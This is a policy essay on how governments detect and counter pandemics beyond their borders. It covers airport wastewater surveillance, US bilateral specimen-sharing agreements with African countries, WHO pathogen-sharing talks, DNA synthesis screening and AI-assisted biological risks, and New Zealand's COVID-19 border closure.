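St-Onge and colleagues simulated a worldwide system in which 20 airports tested aircraft wastewater. These were the three busiest international airports in each of the six World Health Organization (WHO) regions, plus one each in South America and Oceania. The researchers divided the world into more than 3,200 areas linked by real flight data, started an outbreak in each area in turn with 20 infected people, and let travelers spread it. The simulated virus resembled COVID-19, with each patient infecting two others on average and cases doubling about every 3.4 days.

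The network took an average of 14.2 days to detect an outbreak that began in Geneva and 66.5 days to detect one that began in Kalemie, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Typical detection times differed much less between continents than between these two cities, but they varied widely among places within each continent.

| Where the outbreak starts | Median place: average days to first detection | Range for the middle 90 percent of places |
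|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 32 | 18–56 |
| Europe | 33 | 19–55 |
| North America | 35 | 21–46 |
| Asia | 41 | 21–59 |
| Africa | 43 | 23–71 |
| South America | 45 | 27–63 |

The slow cases were slow mainly because few people fly abroad from those places. Sometimes the virus had to cause a second outbreak in a better-connected city before it reached any of the 20 airports. By then the original outbreak was much larger, but usually a few dozen infected people had gone abroad, wherever it had started.

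Adding more airports helped little. The network of 20 was only about 20 percent slower to detect an outbreak than one with every international airport in the world, and doubling its size cut detection time by less than 10 percent. Testing fewer planes also delayed detection less than one might expect. If the chance of detecting each infected traveler falls by half, the outbreak has to grow to about twice the size before someone detects it, which takes one doubling time.

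The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a country would detect an outbreak if foreign airports were monitored too. Suppose the country's own airports receive one-eighth of the infected travelers who pass through the whole network. If it monitors only those airports, detection takes about three doublings longer, or 10 days for this virus. If its share is half, the delay is only 3.4 days. Whatever the doubling time, a country with a one-eighth share detects the outbreak when it is eight times as large as when the whole network would have detected it.

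Whether those 10 days justify the effort depends on how the country would use them. If each infected arrival has a 16 percent chance of detection, a country working alone will detect the virus after an average of about six infected people have landed. A shared network also needs about six, but they may land at any of its airports, so the warning could come before the first one reaches that country. The earlier warning is very valuable to a government that hopes to help contain the outbreak at its source or stop the first chain of infection at home, but one that mainly wants to prepare hospitals and order tests can do much of that after the later warning.

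St-Onge and colleagues also applied their model to the Alpha variant of COVID-19, which Britain reported on December 14, 2020. In the model, the network first detected the variant on a median date of October 29, more than six weeks earlier. When they cut the chance of detecting each infected traveler from 16 to 4 percent, the median became November 13, still a month before Britain's report. Identifying Britain as the source took about 20 detections, which the network would probably have collected by December 5. The model leaves out false positives and waste left in the tanks from earlier flights, so real operators would probably have needed longer to be sure.

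A country could get such warnings without the agreement of the place where an outbreak begins. When St-Onge and colleagues chose airports to detect outbreaks in Africa, many of the best were in Europe, and Paris Charles de Gaulle ranked second. Sampling there would require France's consent but not that of the African governments. Britain and the United States already cooperate in this way. Their health agencies jointly published the *Aviation wastewater qPCR dataset (US-UK research collaboration)* (2026), which gives results for seven pathogens in wastewater from flights between the two countries.

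Since 2021, the American program has expanded from COVID-19 to other viruses and from swabs to wastewater and air samples, but it still samples only at US airports. Wastewater sampling could also be used more intrusively, by collecting sewage outside another country's laboratories, probably without its permission. Brett Giroir, who led COVID testing in the first Trump administration, told CBS News that years earlier, at the Pentagon's research agency, he had looked at wastewater as a way to tell whether foreign facilities were making biological weapons.

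### An outbreak that airports missed

Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus in May 2026. But a senior WHO official said in August that sequencing suggested the virus had been spreading since about February, according to the disaster-monitoring service RSOE EDIS (2026). By July 30 there were 3,605 confirmed cases and 1,587 deaths, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) describes the outbreak as the largest Ebola outbreak ever reported in the country.

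US airports apparently gave no warning of the Ebola outbreak in Congo. In early 2025, CDC had no test for Ebola in aircraft wastewater. Special screening of passengers from the region began at Dulles on May 20, 2026 (CDC, *Enhanced Ebola Airport Screening Begins at Washington-Dulles International Airport*, 2026), after news of the outbreak had already come from Congo. The simulated Kalemie outbreak spread much more easily than Ebola does, so its 66 days are not a forecast for Ebola, but in both cases an outbreak in a remote area can become very large before anyone infected boards an international flight.

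American officials have defended watching for disease both at home airports and abroad. When the airport program reached a million volunteers, Jim O'Neill, then acting director of CDC, praised it as a tool that worked "without reliance on unaccountable global bureaucracies". In its global health report for 2025, CDC argued that protecting Americans means stopping threats wherever they emerge, and credited its experts in more than 60 countries with helping to find them. The report's argument is stronger for a disease like Ebola, because the first useful evidence will nearly always be in a clinic near the outbreak.

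However, foreign experts do not guarantee early detection. The outbreak began in Ituri province, in one of Congo's most remote areas, where years of rebel conflict had already made health care hard to reach. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), health authorities had also declared several earlier Ebola outbreaks weeks or months late. Ituri probably most needed safe clinics and a nearby laboratory that could test for the right virus. Another country can help pay for those with Congo's agreement, and Congolese staff can run them.

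### Looking for any pathogen

A PCR test relies on short pieces of genetic material that match a known target, so it finds only viruses the laboratory has chosen in advance. In early 2025 CDC tested aircraft wastewater for seven viruses: SARS-CoV-2, influenza A, influenza B, RSV, mpox virus and two that cause common infections. Those tests could all have missed a new virus from an unfamiliar family.

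Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample, so in principle it can detect a virus that nobody has seen before, including an engineered one. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) describes its drawbacks: it costs more than PCR, usually takes at least several days, and can pick up human DNA, which raises privacy questions. Hybrid capture is a compromise that uses molecular probes to pull out anything on a long list of known pathogens. It can watch for many familiar threats at once, but it may miss a truly new virus.

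Sequencing wastewater is expensive mainly because so much of the material in it is irrelevant. In city sewage, only about one sequence in 10,000 comes from a virus that infects people. Most of the rest comes from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer pipes, and aircraft waste doesn't travel through miles of those pipes. In *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, McLaren (2026) compares pooled aircraft waste from Boston's Logan airport with sewage from the treatment plant that serves the city. In samples from four days in December 2023, the share of genetic material that came from human viruses was typically 13 times higher in the aircraft waste.

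That cuts the cost of sequencing almost in proportion. If one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, McLaren's team estimates that finding the virus takes about $1,000 of sequencing in city sewage but only $75 in aircraft waste. At one infection in 10,000 people, both figures should be about ten times higher. But an aircraft sample contains waste from far fewer people than a sample from a city plant, and if none of them has the virus, more sequencing won't find it. The Boston results also come from one airport in one season.

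Testing city sewage is a useful second check because it can reveal infections missed at the airport. Adalja and colleagues cite a Houston program that does metagenomic tests for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing twice a week would cost $52,000 a year per sewer district, or $52 million for 1,000 districts. They caution that nobody has yet shown that other places could match Houston's price. Work on recognizing an entirely new engineered pathogen in sewage is also still very small in scale, and private donors and companies fund most of it.

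The United States could afford such a system but is spending less on this kind of surveillance. CDC had about $360 million a year for genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, enough for about 1,500 sampling sites covering 45 percent of the population. It received $155 million for 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. Adalja and colleagues found that in at least some cases nobody routinely passes airport screening results to the nearest city. Fixing that would take very little money and would not require any foreign government's permission.

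## Obtaining pathogen samples from other countries after the US left the WHO

Airport testing gives the United States a sample of a foreign virus only if an infected traveler brings it, and even then CDC may fail to grow the virus from the swab, as happened at Dulles. For most dangerous new diseases, the first samples are in a clinic or laboratory near the outbreak, and another government decides who gets them.

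The United States left the WHO after President Trump took office in 2025 and lost access to the organization's network for tracking outbreaks. His administration also dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American aid agency, and ended 80 percent of global health awards, according to Public Citizen's *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026). Yet in the America First Global Health Strategy, released on September 18, 2025, the State Department promised to stop outbreaks before they reach the United States. The administration wanted fewer commitments abroad but still needed virus samples from other countries, so it sought them through separate deals with each country.

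### What samples and sequences are for

A laboratory can send a pathogen's genetic sequence anywhere in seconds. The sequence can reveal changes that might make existing tests miss the pathogen, and it is sometimes enough to start work on a vaccine. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020 from a sequence that Chinese scientists had published. But testing a drug or vaccine usually requires the virus itself, and blood and tissue samples help scientists check that a diagnostic test works on real patients.

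One shipment of samples is rarely enough, because pathogens keep changing. For example, manufacturers remake flu vaccines every year to match the strains that laboratories around the world have found. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) notes that laboratories often send details with each sample, such as where it came from and the patient's age and sex, which help others follow an outbreak.

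Countries need pathogen samples from abroad because they cannot count on what they already have at home to protect them from a new disease. Existing defenses sometimes help. When mpox spread internationally, a vaccine developed against smallpox, a related virus, also reduced the risk of mpox.

### What the agreements require

Each deal starts with a memorandum of understanding about money. *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (KFF, 2026), a tracker by a health policy research group, describes these memorandums as five-year plans, from 2026 to 2030, under which American aid falls while the partner's own health spending rises. The State Department had signed 36 of them by October 8, 2026. Its press release, *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (allAfrica, 2026), puts their total value at $27.2 billion, of which the United States would provide $16.1 billion. The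 deals were supposed to take effect on October 1, but the day before, Cullinan (2026) reported in *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation* that they were not ready.

The template for these memoranda, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding*, sets deadlines for handling outbreaks. The partner country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, tell the US government within 1 day of detection, and complete its first response within another 7 days, while consulting American officials. The United States plans to help train disease investigators, and the partner pays their salaries. The template also calls for a separate 25-year agreement on sharing specimens.

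The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) requires the partner country to begin sending samples and related data within five days of an American request. The US government may pass them to as many as ten American companies or other organizations to develop tests and treatments. If a resulting product is "primarily" based on the partner's samples, the United States promises to give the partner's requests priority second only to its own domestic needs, and to make its best efforts to charge the partner no more than it pays itself. All of this depends on available funds. If the partner fails to share, the United States may change or end its aid.

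Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, points out that developers often combine material from several sources, so the word "primarily" could let the United States argue that no single country's samples were the main basis for a vaccine.

The 25-year term has drawn much of the criticism. *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs*, a brief by Syam and Munoz Tellez (2025) for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argued that the arrangement would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic. However, once the funding memorandum is no longer in effect, either side can leave before the 25 years are up by giving a year's notice. A country whose memorandum expires at the end of 2030 could be free of the duty to share samples a year later, though the United States could keep using any samples it already had.

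Some countries negotiated better terms. The U.S. State Department's *Nigeria Health Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), signed on December 19, lasts five years and can be renewed for five more if both governments agree. The United States must tell Nigeria in writing when it passes a sample to an American organization, credit Nigerian institutions in publications, and consult Nigeria before cutting aid over a failure to share. Nigeria also won a promise of donated products, but the money for them may come out of aid the United States has already planned to give it. The agreement drops the limit of ten recipients, so Nigeria has less say over how many organizations get its samples.

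Public Citizen compared seven signed agreements with the template and found most of the wording unchanged. Only Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda had changed the section on benefits. By late July 2026 the group knew of at least eleven countries that had signed specimen agreements, far fewer than had signed funding memoranda.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the eleven, signed its memorandum on February 26, 2026, at about the time Ebola began spreading unnoticed in Ituri. The outbreak shows the limits of a right to request samples, though it did not test the deals themselves, which had not yet taken effect. The United States can request a sample only after somebody has noticed that people are ill. The money for laboratories and investigators may therefore increase American warning time more than the duty to share samples does.

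### How the requests grew

Receiving a sample that another government sends is the lowest level of reach. Some of the deals go further. In July 2026, Sharon Lerner and Anna Maria Barry-Jester of ProPublica described an agreement that gives the United States direct, real-time access to nine of Uganda's health data systems for seven years, including the one that manages patients' electronic medical records. This is observation abroad, because American officials can look at the data themselves instead of only receiving what Uganda sends. The agreement calls for combined data without names, but privacy experts worry that someone could identify patients.

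The State Department told ProPublica that it needs the data to improve health in partner countries and keep Americans safe. Auditing is also a reasonable purpose, since the United States is paying for much of the care. But early warning of an epidemic hardly requires seven years of access to a medical records system. A count of unusual illnesses and prompt samples from the sickest patients would provide most of that warning.

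The bargaining also spread to minerals. According to *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026), Congo and Guinea signed agreements alongside the health deals that gave the United States favorable access to their minerals. The requests grew because American negotiators had something their partners badly needed, not because an outbreak made copper or cobalt necessary. This process differs from Galbraith's turbulent frontier, where each advance created a new danger to deal with.

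### Kenya, Zimbabwe and Zambia

Kenya was the first country to sign a memorandum, on December 4, 2025, but its government said it had not signed a specimen agreement. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reported that Kenya would share data on request only if its regulators approved and the data concerned work that the United States supports. A Kenyan health official said the two countries would test outbreak specimens jointly instead. In September 2026, Cullinan reported that Kenyan civil society groups were challenging the deal in court despite these limits. Tanzania signed a memorandum in July 2026, and its health minister said it too had no specimen agreement.

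In February 2026 Zimbabwe's government rejected a $365 million deal, partly because of the demands for data and specimens. A government spokesperson, Nick Mangwana, said that under the deal Zimbabwe would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance that its people could get the resulting products in a crisis. In August another official told Parliament that the government had not known what the Americans intended to do with the data. allAfrica's *U.S. Disputes Zimbabwean Govt's Recent Account* (2026) reported that the US embassy disputed this.

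The United States ended its health programs in Zimbabwe at the end of September. ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026) quotes the American ambassador, Pamela Tremont, as saying, "We respect Zimbabwe's sovereign decision." She also credited two decades of American support with helping Zimbabwe treat more than 95 percent of people living with HIV.

Zambia held out and got better terms. Its foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, objected to the United States tying health money to a separate deal on critical minerals (allAfrica, *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal As Zimbabwe Rejects Terms*, 2026). According to a leaked State Department memo, which *The New York Times* reported on in March 2026, the United States would get what it wanted only by showing it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". On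 October 6 the health minister, Roma Chilengi, announced a revised deal and said that "Zambia will not be obliged to share any specimen" (Zimba, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*, 2026). The two governments signed it two days later, with $1.52 billion from the United States, and left minerals for separate talks.

Within about a week, the United States cut off one country that refused its terms and funded a neighbor, Zambia, that had also refused to share specimens. Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer, which may have helped it get a deal. American officials evidently did not consider a Zambian promise of specimens essential to American safety. The final deal still includes more than $13 million to help Zambia detect and respond to outbreaks.

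### Indonesia and the price of a sample

Governments had argued over the same exchange twenty years earlier. In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending flu samples to the WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network, whose laboratories tracked flu viruses and helped choose strains for vaccines. Indonesia was then the country worst affected by H5N1, a bird flu that many experts expected to cause the next pandemic. Its government objected that the network had no rules ensuring that Indonesians could get vaccines made using their samples.

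Through 2007, Indonesia held most of the samples of the flu virus that other countries most wanted, and it would not share them freely. Withholding them risked slowing work on vaccines that Indonesia's own people might need, but the government had few other ways to get richer countries to negotiate. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which combined the sharing of flu viruses with legal guarantees about how vaccines and other products would be distributed. Members took more than four years to agree on what countries would get in return for samples, and the agreement covered only influenza.

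The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on May 20, 2025, is meant to extend the exchange to other pathogens. The members left the hardest part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their sequences, and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The agreement cannot take effect until the members finish the annex.

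Two proposals were under consideration in July 2026, one from the African countries and one from the European Union. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts, but differ on where to keep samples and data and when the duty to share benefits should begin. Under the African proposal, manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of their output of relevant products during a health emergency, half as donations and half at cost. The WHO would coordinate distribution according to need, so a country wouldn't have to prove that a vaccine came from its own samples.

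| | US template | Nigeria's agreement | African proposal for PABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get samples | The US government and up to ten American organizations it chooses | The US government and any American organizations able to help develop products, with written notice to Nigeria | Registered users who first accept the terms |
| What the provider gets | A place behind American domestic needs | Priority access and donations, possibly paid for from existing aid | A share of the 20 percent set aside, according to need |
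| What backs the promises | Possible loss of aid if the partner doesn't share | The same, but only after consultation | Manufacturers' binding contracts with the WHO |

The United States isn't taking part in the talks, but its bilateral agreements could still weaken any agreement they produce. The African plan works only if companies must accept its terms to get samples. A company that can get the same virus from the US government has less reason to give up a fifth of its output. Under the specimen agreements, a partner's membership in any multilateral system also must not interfere with its duties to the United States.

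Public Citizen suggests that African countries could limit the damage by always sharing through public databases instead of sending samples directly. This may not work because the current wording allows a country to use a database in place of direct sharing "if requested by the U.S. Government", which seems to leave the choice to the United States.

### Why the talks are slow

The WHO's members had hoped to adopt the annex in May 2026, but on May 22 they gave themselves another year. On November 13, after two more weeks of talks, they said they still aimed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Patnaik (2026) reported in *A Closer Look* that informal talks continued in Geneva in early December.

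Much of the disagreement is about the early days of an outbreak, when a sample is most useful to other countries. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in the September talks, many countries, especially rich ones, wanted governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since scientists sometimes find new viruses that live in remote animal populations and pose no immediate danger to people.

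Some rich countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, without promising vaccines or drugs at that stage. Ebola has caused such emergencies but never a pandemic. One delegate from a developing country said their side cannot accept a duty to share samples early if rich countries won't share benefits early. This seems fair, because rich countries want samples early, when an outbreak is easiest to contain, and early vaccines and drugs would help contain it too.

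The slow progress is the best US argument for separate deals. For most pathogens, there is still no multilateral agreement in force that obliges a country to share samples, and even the WHO's flu network could not make Indonesia do so. A bilateral promise to start sharing within five days is, on paper, more than the WHO can offer. But the United States could have sought such promises while staying in the WHO and kept receiving the organization's warnings.

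### Consent under dependence

Governments signed the bilateral deals, so in the plain sense they consented to this reach. Defenders can point out that Ghana and Zimbabwe declined, that Kenya and Zambia refused to share specimens and still got funding, and that no country is obliged to give another aid forever. Some governments defend what they signed. *Malawi, US finalise specimen deal, allay fears* (Mwale, 2026) reports that Malawi's health ministry says it will send no data without authorization.

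Critics reply that people can die if a country refuses. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, told ProPublica that a country that accepts the deal will be exploited, but "if you don't take it, you're going to die". Human Rights Watch (2026) argues in *US: Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* that the sudden cuts of 2025 pressured governments to accept harmful conditions. Mangwana said aid should not "create dependencies or serve as a vehicle for strategic extraction".

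The two sides are comparing the deals with different alternatives. The $1.7 billion for Uganda, with conditions attached, is an offer that leaves the country better off than it would be with no aid, but it looks more like a threat to take something away when compared with the aid Uganda had received for years with few conditions. The second comparison seems more accurate where a country had built its HIV treatment around American money and had little time to replace it. The leaked memo on Zambia supports this reading because it treats withdrawing aid as a way to get concessions. The US could also have met its goal of spending less through an orderly reduction over several years, without demanding specimens or minerals.

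A signature is probably better evidence of willing consent in some of these countries than in others. Zambia's is good evidence that its government accepted the final terms, because it had refused the earlier ones and got them changed. Nigeria's is fairly good evidence for the same reason. It is much harder to tell whether a small, aid-dependent country that signed the template almost unchanged thought the terms were fair or saw no alternative.

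Citizens often had no chance to object before their governments signed the agreements. The State Department posted five on March 13, 2026 and removed them days later, and Public Citizen has sued to obtain more records. The court cases in Kenya and Congo are partly a way for people to have a say afterward.

A restrained actor that objects on principle to running other people's affairs should be uneasy about using patients' medicine as leverage. Even one that is merely cautious should worry about whether the samples will arrive. Uganda will receive 45 percent less American health funding in 2030 than when Trump returned to office, so the penalty for breaking its promise will shrink every year. The specimen agreements provide for consultations but no court or arbitrator, and a reluctant health ministry could start the paperwork within five days and still take weeks to send a virus. A partner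 that expects to receive some of the vaccine has a reason to send samples quickly.

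## Engineered pandemics: screening DNA orders abroad or protecting people at home

Governments can guess where natural outbreaks will start, because new viruses often pass to people from animals in places where the two live close together. Someone who made a pathogen on purpose could release it anywhere, including in the country trying to protect itself. That country can try to stop people from making the pathogen, which means influencing what companies sell abroad. It can also protect its own people against whatever is released.

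### How AI changes the threat

Working with dangerous viruses has always taken training, equipment and practice, and AI now supplies some of the training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that leading AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. One model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps people who already have that skill or also makes such work possible for novices.

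In a 2025 trial, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of hands-on tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet, and overall the two groups did about equally well. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and attributed the result to the models often giving bad advice, whereas many people had taken it as proof that book knowledge doesn't get a beginner very far. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do today.

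The British evidence is also mixed. Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) adds that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

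For now, AI probably adds most to what trained people with a laboratory can do, and many countries have such people. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*). It could not determine whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*). In five cases, the users had hidden which country they were in (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). A company can refuse such requests, but it has much less control over software that anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialized biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

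A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, but an attacker might start one in several. That would weaken every defense that depends on knowing the source. Airport staff would no longer know which travelers to test most, and a ban on flights from one country makes sense only if the disease isn't already somewhere else.

### How suppliers check orders for DNA

Biologists often order the DNA they work with by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it to them. Some laboratories now make DNA themselves with machines called benchtop synthesizers. Either way, synthesis turns a design on a computer into physical material, so it is a natural point at which to stop a dangerous design.

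A careful supplier confirms who the customer is and uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert checks whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence, such as vaccine research at a recognized institute. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in this software, which suppliers then patched.

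Screening began as a voluntary practice. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common checks, and the US government issued nonbinding guidance in 2010. In 2024, the government introduced a policy that tied research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. A stronger policy replaced it on November 5, 2026.

Under the new U.S. policy, anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the certification requirements. Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report orders that raise concern, and keep records for at least eight years.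 A new benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy is tied to federal funding, so it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to every supplier. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) for mandatory screening, and major American DNA companies support legislation.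 NIST may also lack the money for its new duties, since the policy makes them "subject to the availability of funding".

### Reaching suppliers in other countries

An American law can compel a company in Boston to screen its orders, but it cannot directly compel a foreign company that sells to customers in its own country. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which had screening that an outsider could identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But interviews in 15 African countries suggested that researchers there encountered little or no screening from the suppliers they used, mostly because few of those countries have clear rules about DNA synthesis.

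Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to screen. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* notes that screening costs money and slows orders down, while the benefit goes to everyone. A company that skips it can charge less, so companies that screen want regulators to hold all their competitors to the same rule.

| | Position in late 2026 | Who has to screen | What it means for a foreign supplier |
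|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers | It must qualify if it wants those customers |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | It must screen if it wants to sell there |
| United Kingdom | Official guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | It can follow the guidance if it chooses |

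The European proposal is the broadest. It also covers benchtop machines and would set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Companies that ignored the rules could be fined up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue.

A country can use its buying power to influence suppliers it cannot regulate. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign companies that want those customers would have to meet American requirements, so Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

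That estimate is probably too high for the current policy. It assumes a rule for the whole American market, whereas the November policy covers only buyers with federal funding. It also assumes that foreign suppliers will screen all their customers once they have built a system for the American ones. Screening everyone would often be simplest, but nothing requires it. A supplier that sells only in its own region isn't affected.

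Common standards reach further because they don't depend on American or European customers. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published the first internationally negotiated standard for screening DNA orders. The nonprofit IBBIS offers a screening tool called the Common Mechanism, which experts from four continents helped develop. IBBIS is based in Geneva so that the tool won't look like the project of any one power. Mehta and Hopkins write that China has no national screening policy, yet its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke take part in the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

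Zakaria and colleagues warn against asking for too much at once. A small supplier without a security expert may give up if it must start with the most advanced screening available. They would start with basic software and simple identity checks, supported by subsidies, and add the rest later. This seems right, because protection depends heavily on the least careful suppliers, and improving their screening helps more than further refining it at the best ones. Sentinel Bio, which funds this work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

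For a restrained actor, this is a mild form of outward reach. The purchasing rule binds only the country's own researchers, and a foreign company chooses whether to qualify. If NIST then tests the company's screening, it is observing abroad with the company's consent. The company's government may have had no say, but a supplier that refuses loses only some sales, while a country that refused an American specimen agreement could lose its HIV programs. The reach could still grow if Congress adopts NTI's proposal to cover suppliers' sales to foreign customers too, or if a government that relies on foreign screening feels it has to do something about the countries that won't cooperate.

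Even perfect screening would not stop natural diseases, or a government with a secret weapons program that can make its own DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who calls screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

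### New Zealand's closed border

New Zealand tried nationwide protection at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found its first case on February 28, 2020, closed its border to nearly everyone except citizens and residents on March 19, and ordered most people to stay at home from March 25. The government aimed to eliminate the spread of the virus inside the country, while most Western governments hoped only to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. By June 8 the country had no known active cases, and the government lifted almost every restriction except the border closure.

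Returning citizens spent 14 days in government-run quarantine hotels. The virus got past the border several times, and officials used tests, contact tracing and short lockdowns to eliminate it again. For most of the next year New Zealanders went to work, school and concerts much as they had before the pandemic.

By the end of 2021, about 50 people in New Zealand had died of COVID-19, while Ireland, which has a similar population, had reported nearly 6,000 deaths. Countries count COVID deaths differently, so it is fairer to compare excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would predict. The WHO estimated that over 2020 and 2021 Britain had 109 excess deaths a year for every 100,000 people. New Zealand had 28 fewer deaths a year than expected for every 100,000 people, partly because closing the border and keeping people apart also stopped influenza. If New Zealand, with 5.1 million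 people, had had Britain's excess death rate, about 14,000 more of its people would have died in those two years.

That figure probably overstates the effect of policy alone. New Zealand is a remote island with few points of entry, and the virus reached Britain earlier and in many more places at once. But Britain is also an island, and it did not close its border in early 2020.

The more contagious Delta variant ended New Zealand's elimination policy. Officials found one case in Auckland on August 17, 2021, and locked down the whole country that night, but this time the virus kept spreading. On October 4, the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that the government would move away from elimination. About a fifth of the population had received two vaccine doses when the outbreak began, and by mid-December 90 percent of people aged 12 and over had. The border reopened in stages during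 2022, and more than 2,000 people died of COVID-19 that year as Omicron spread. Even so, researchers in New Zealand later estimated that deaths from 2020 to 2023 were less than 1 percent above the expected number.

The border closure gave New Zealand time to get the vaccine, but it cost a great deal of public money. It didn't require reaching into other countries' territory, but it placed a heavy burden on New Zealanders overseas, who had to compete for a limited number of quarantine rooms. In 2022 the High Court found that the system for allocating rooms had unjustifiably restricted some citizens' right to come home.

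New Zealand posted nobody overseas to do any of this, but it relied on other countries. Its tests, like everyone's, depended on the genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had published. News from Wuhan and northern Italy showed what would happen if the government waited. Michael Baker, an epidemiologist who pressed for elimination, has said a WHO report on China's success in containing the virus persuaded him that elimination was possible. New Zealand also imported its vaccine, and when demand jumped in September 2021, it had to buy 250,000 spare doses from Spain and 500,000 from Denmark to keep its vaccination program going.

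This strategy could work much less well against an engineered pandemic. New Zealand had about two months between the first foreign reports and its first case. If an attacker released a pathogen in several countries at once, New Zealand might not have that time. If it were one of those countries, closing the border would only keep the disease inside.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators and clean indoor air protect people from airborne pathogens. They work even if nobody has identified the pathogen, so in principle they protect just as well against a new virus.

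A respirator is a tight-fitting mask. The common disposable type, the N95, filters out at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard test, though air leaking around the edges reduces the protection. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator lets through a tenth of what is in the air. Suppose the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is the dose of virus a person breathes in. If an unprotected nurse has a 50 percent chance of infection during one shift, *d* is about 0.69. A respirator cuts the dose to 0.069 and the chance to about 7 percent. Over ten such shifts, however, the nurse's total chance of infection is again 50 percent. Respirators help a great deal with brief exposures, but people who face the virus every day need other protection too.

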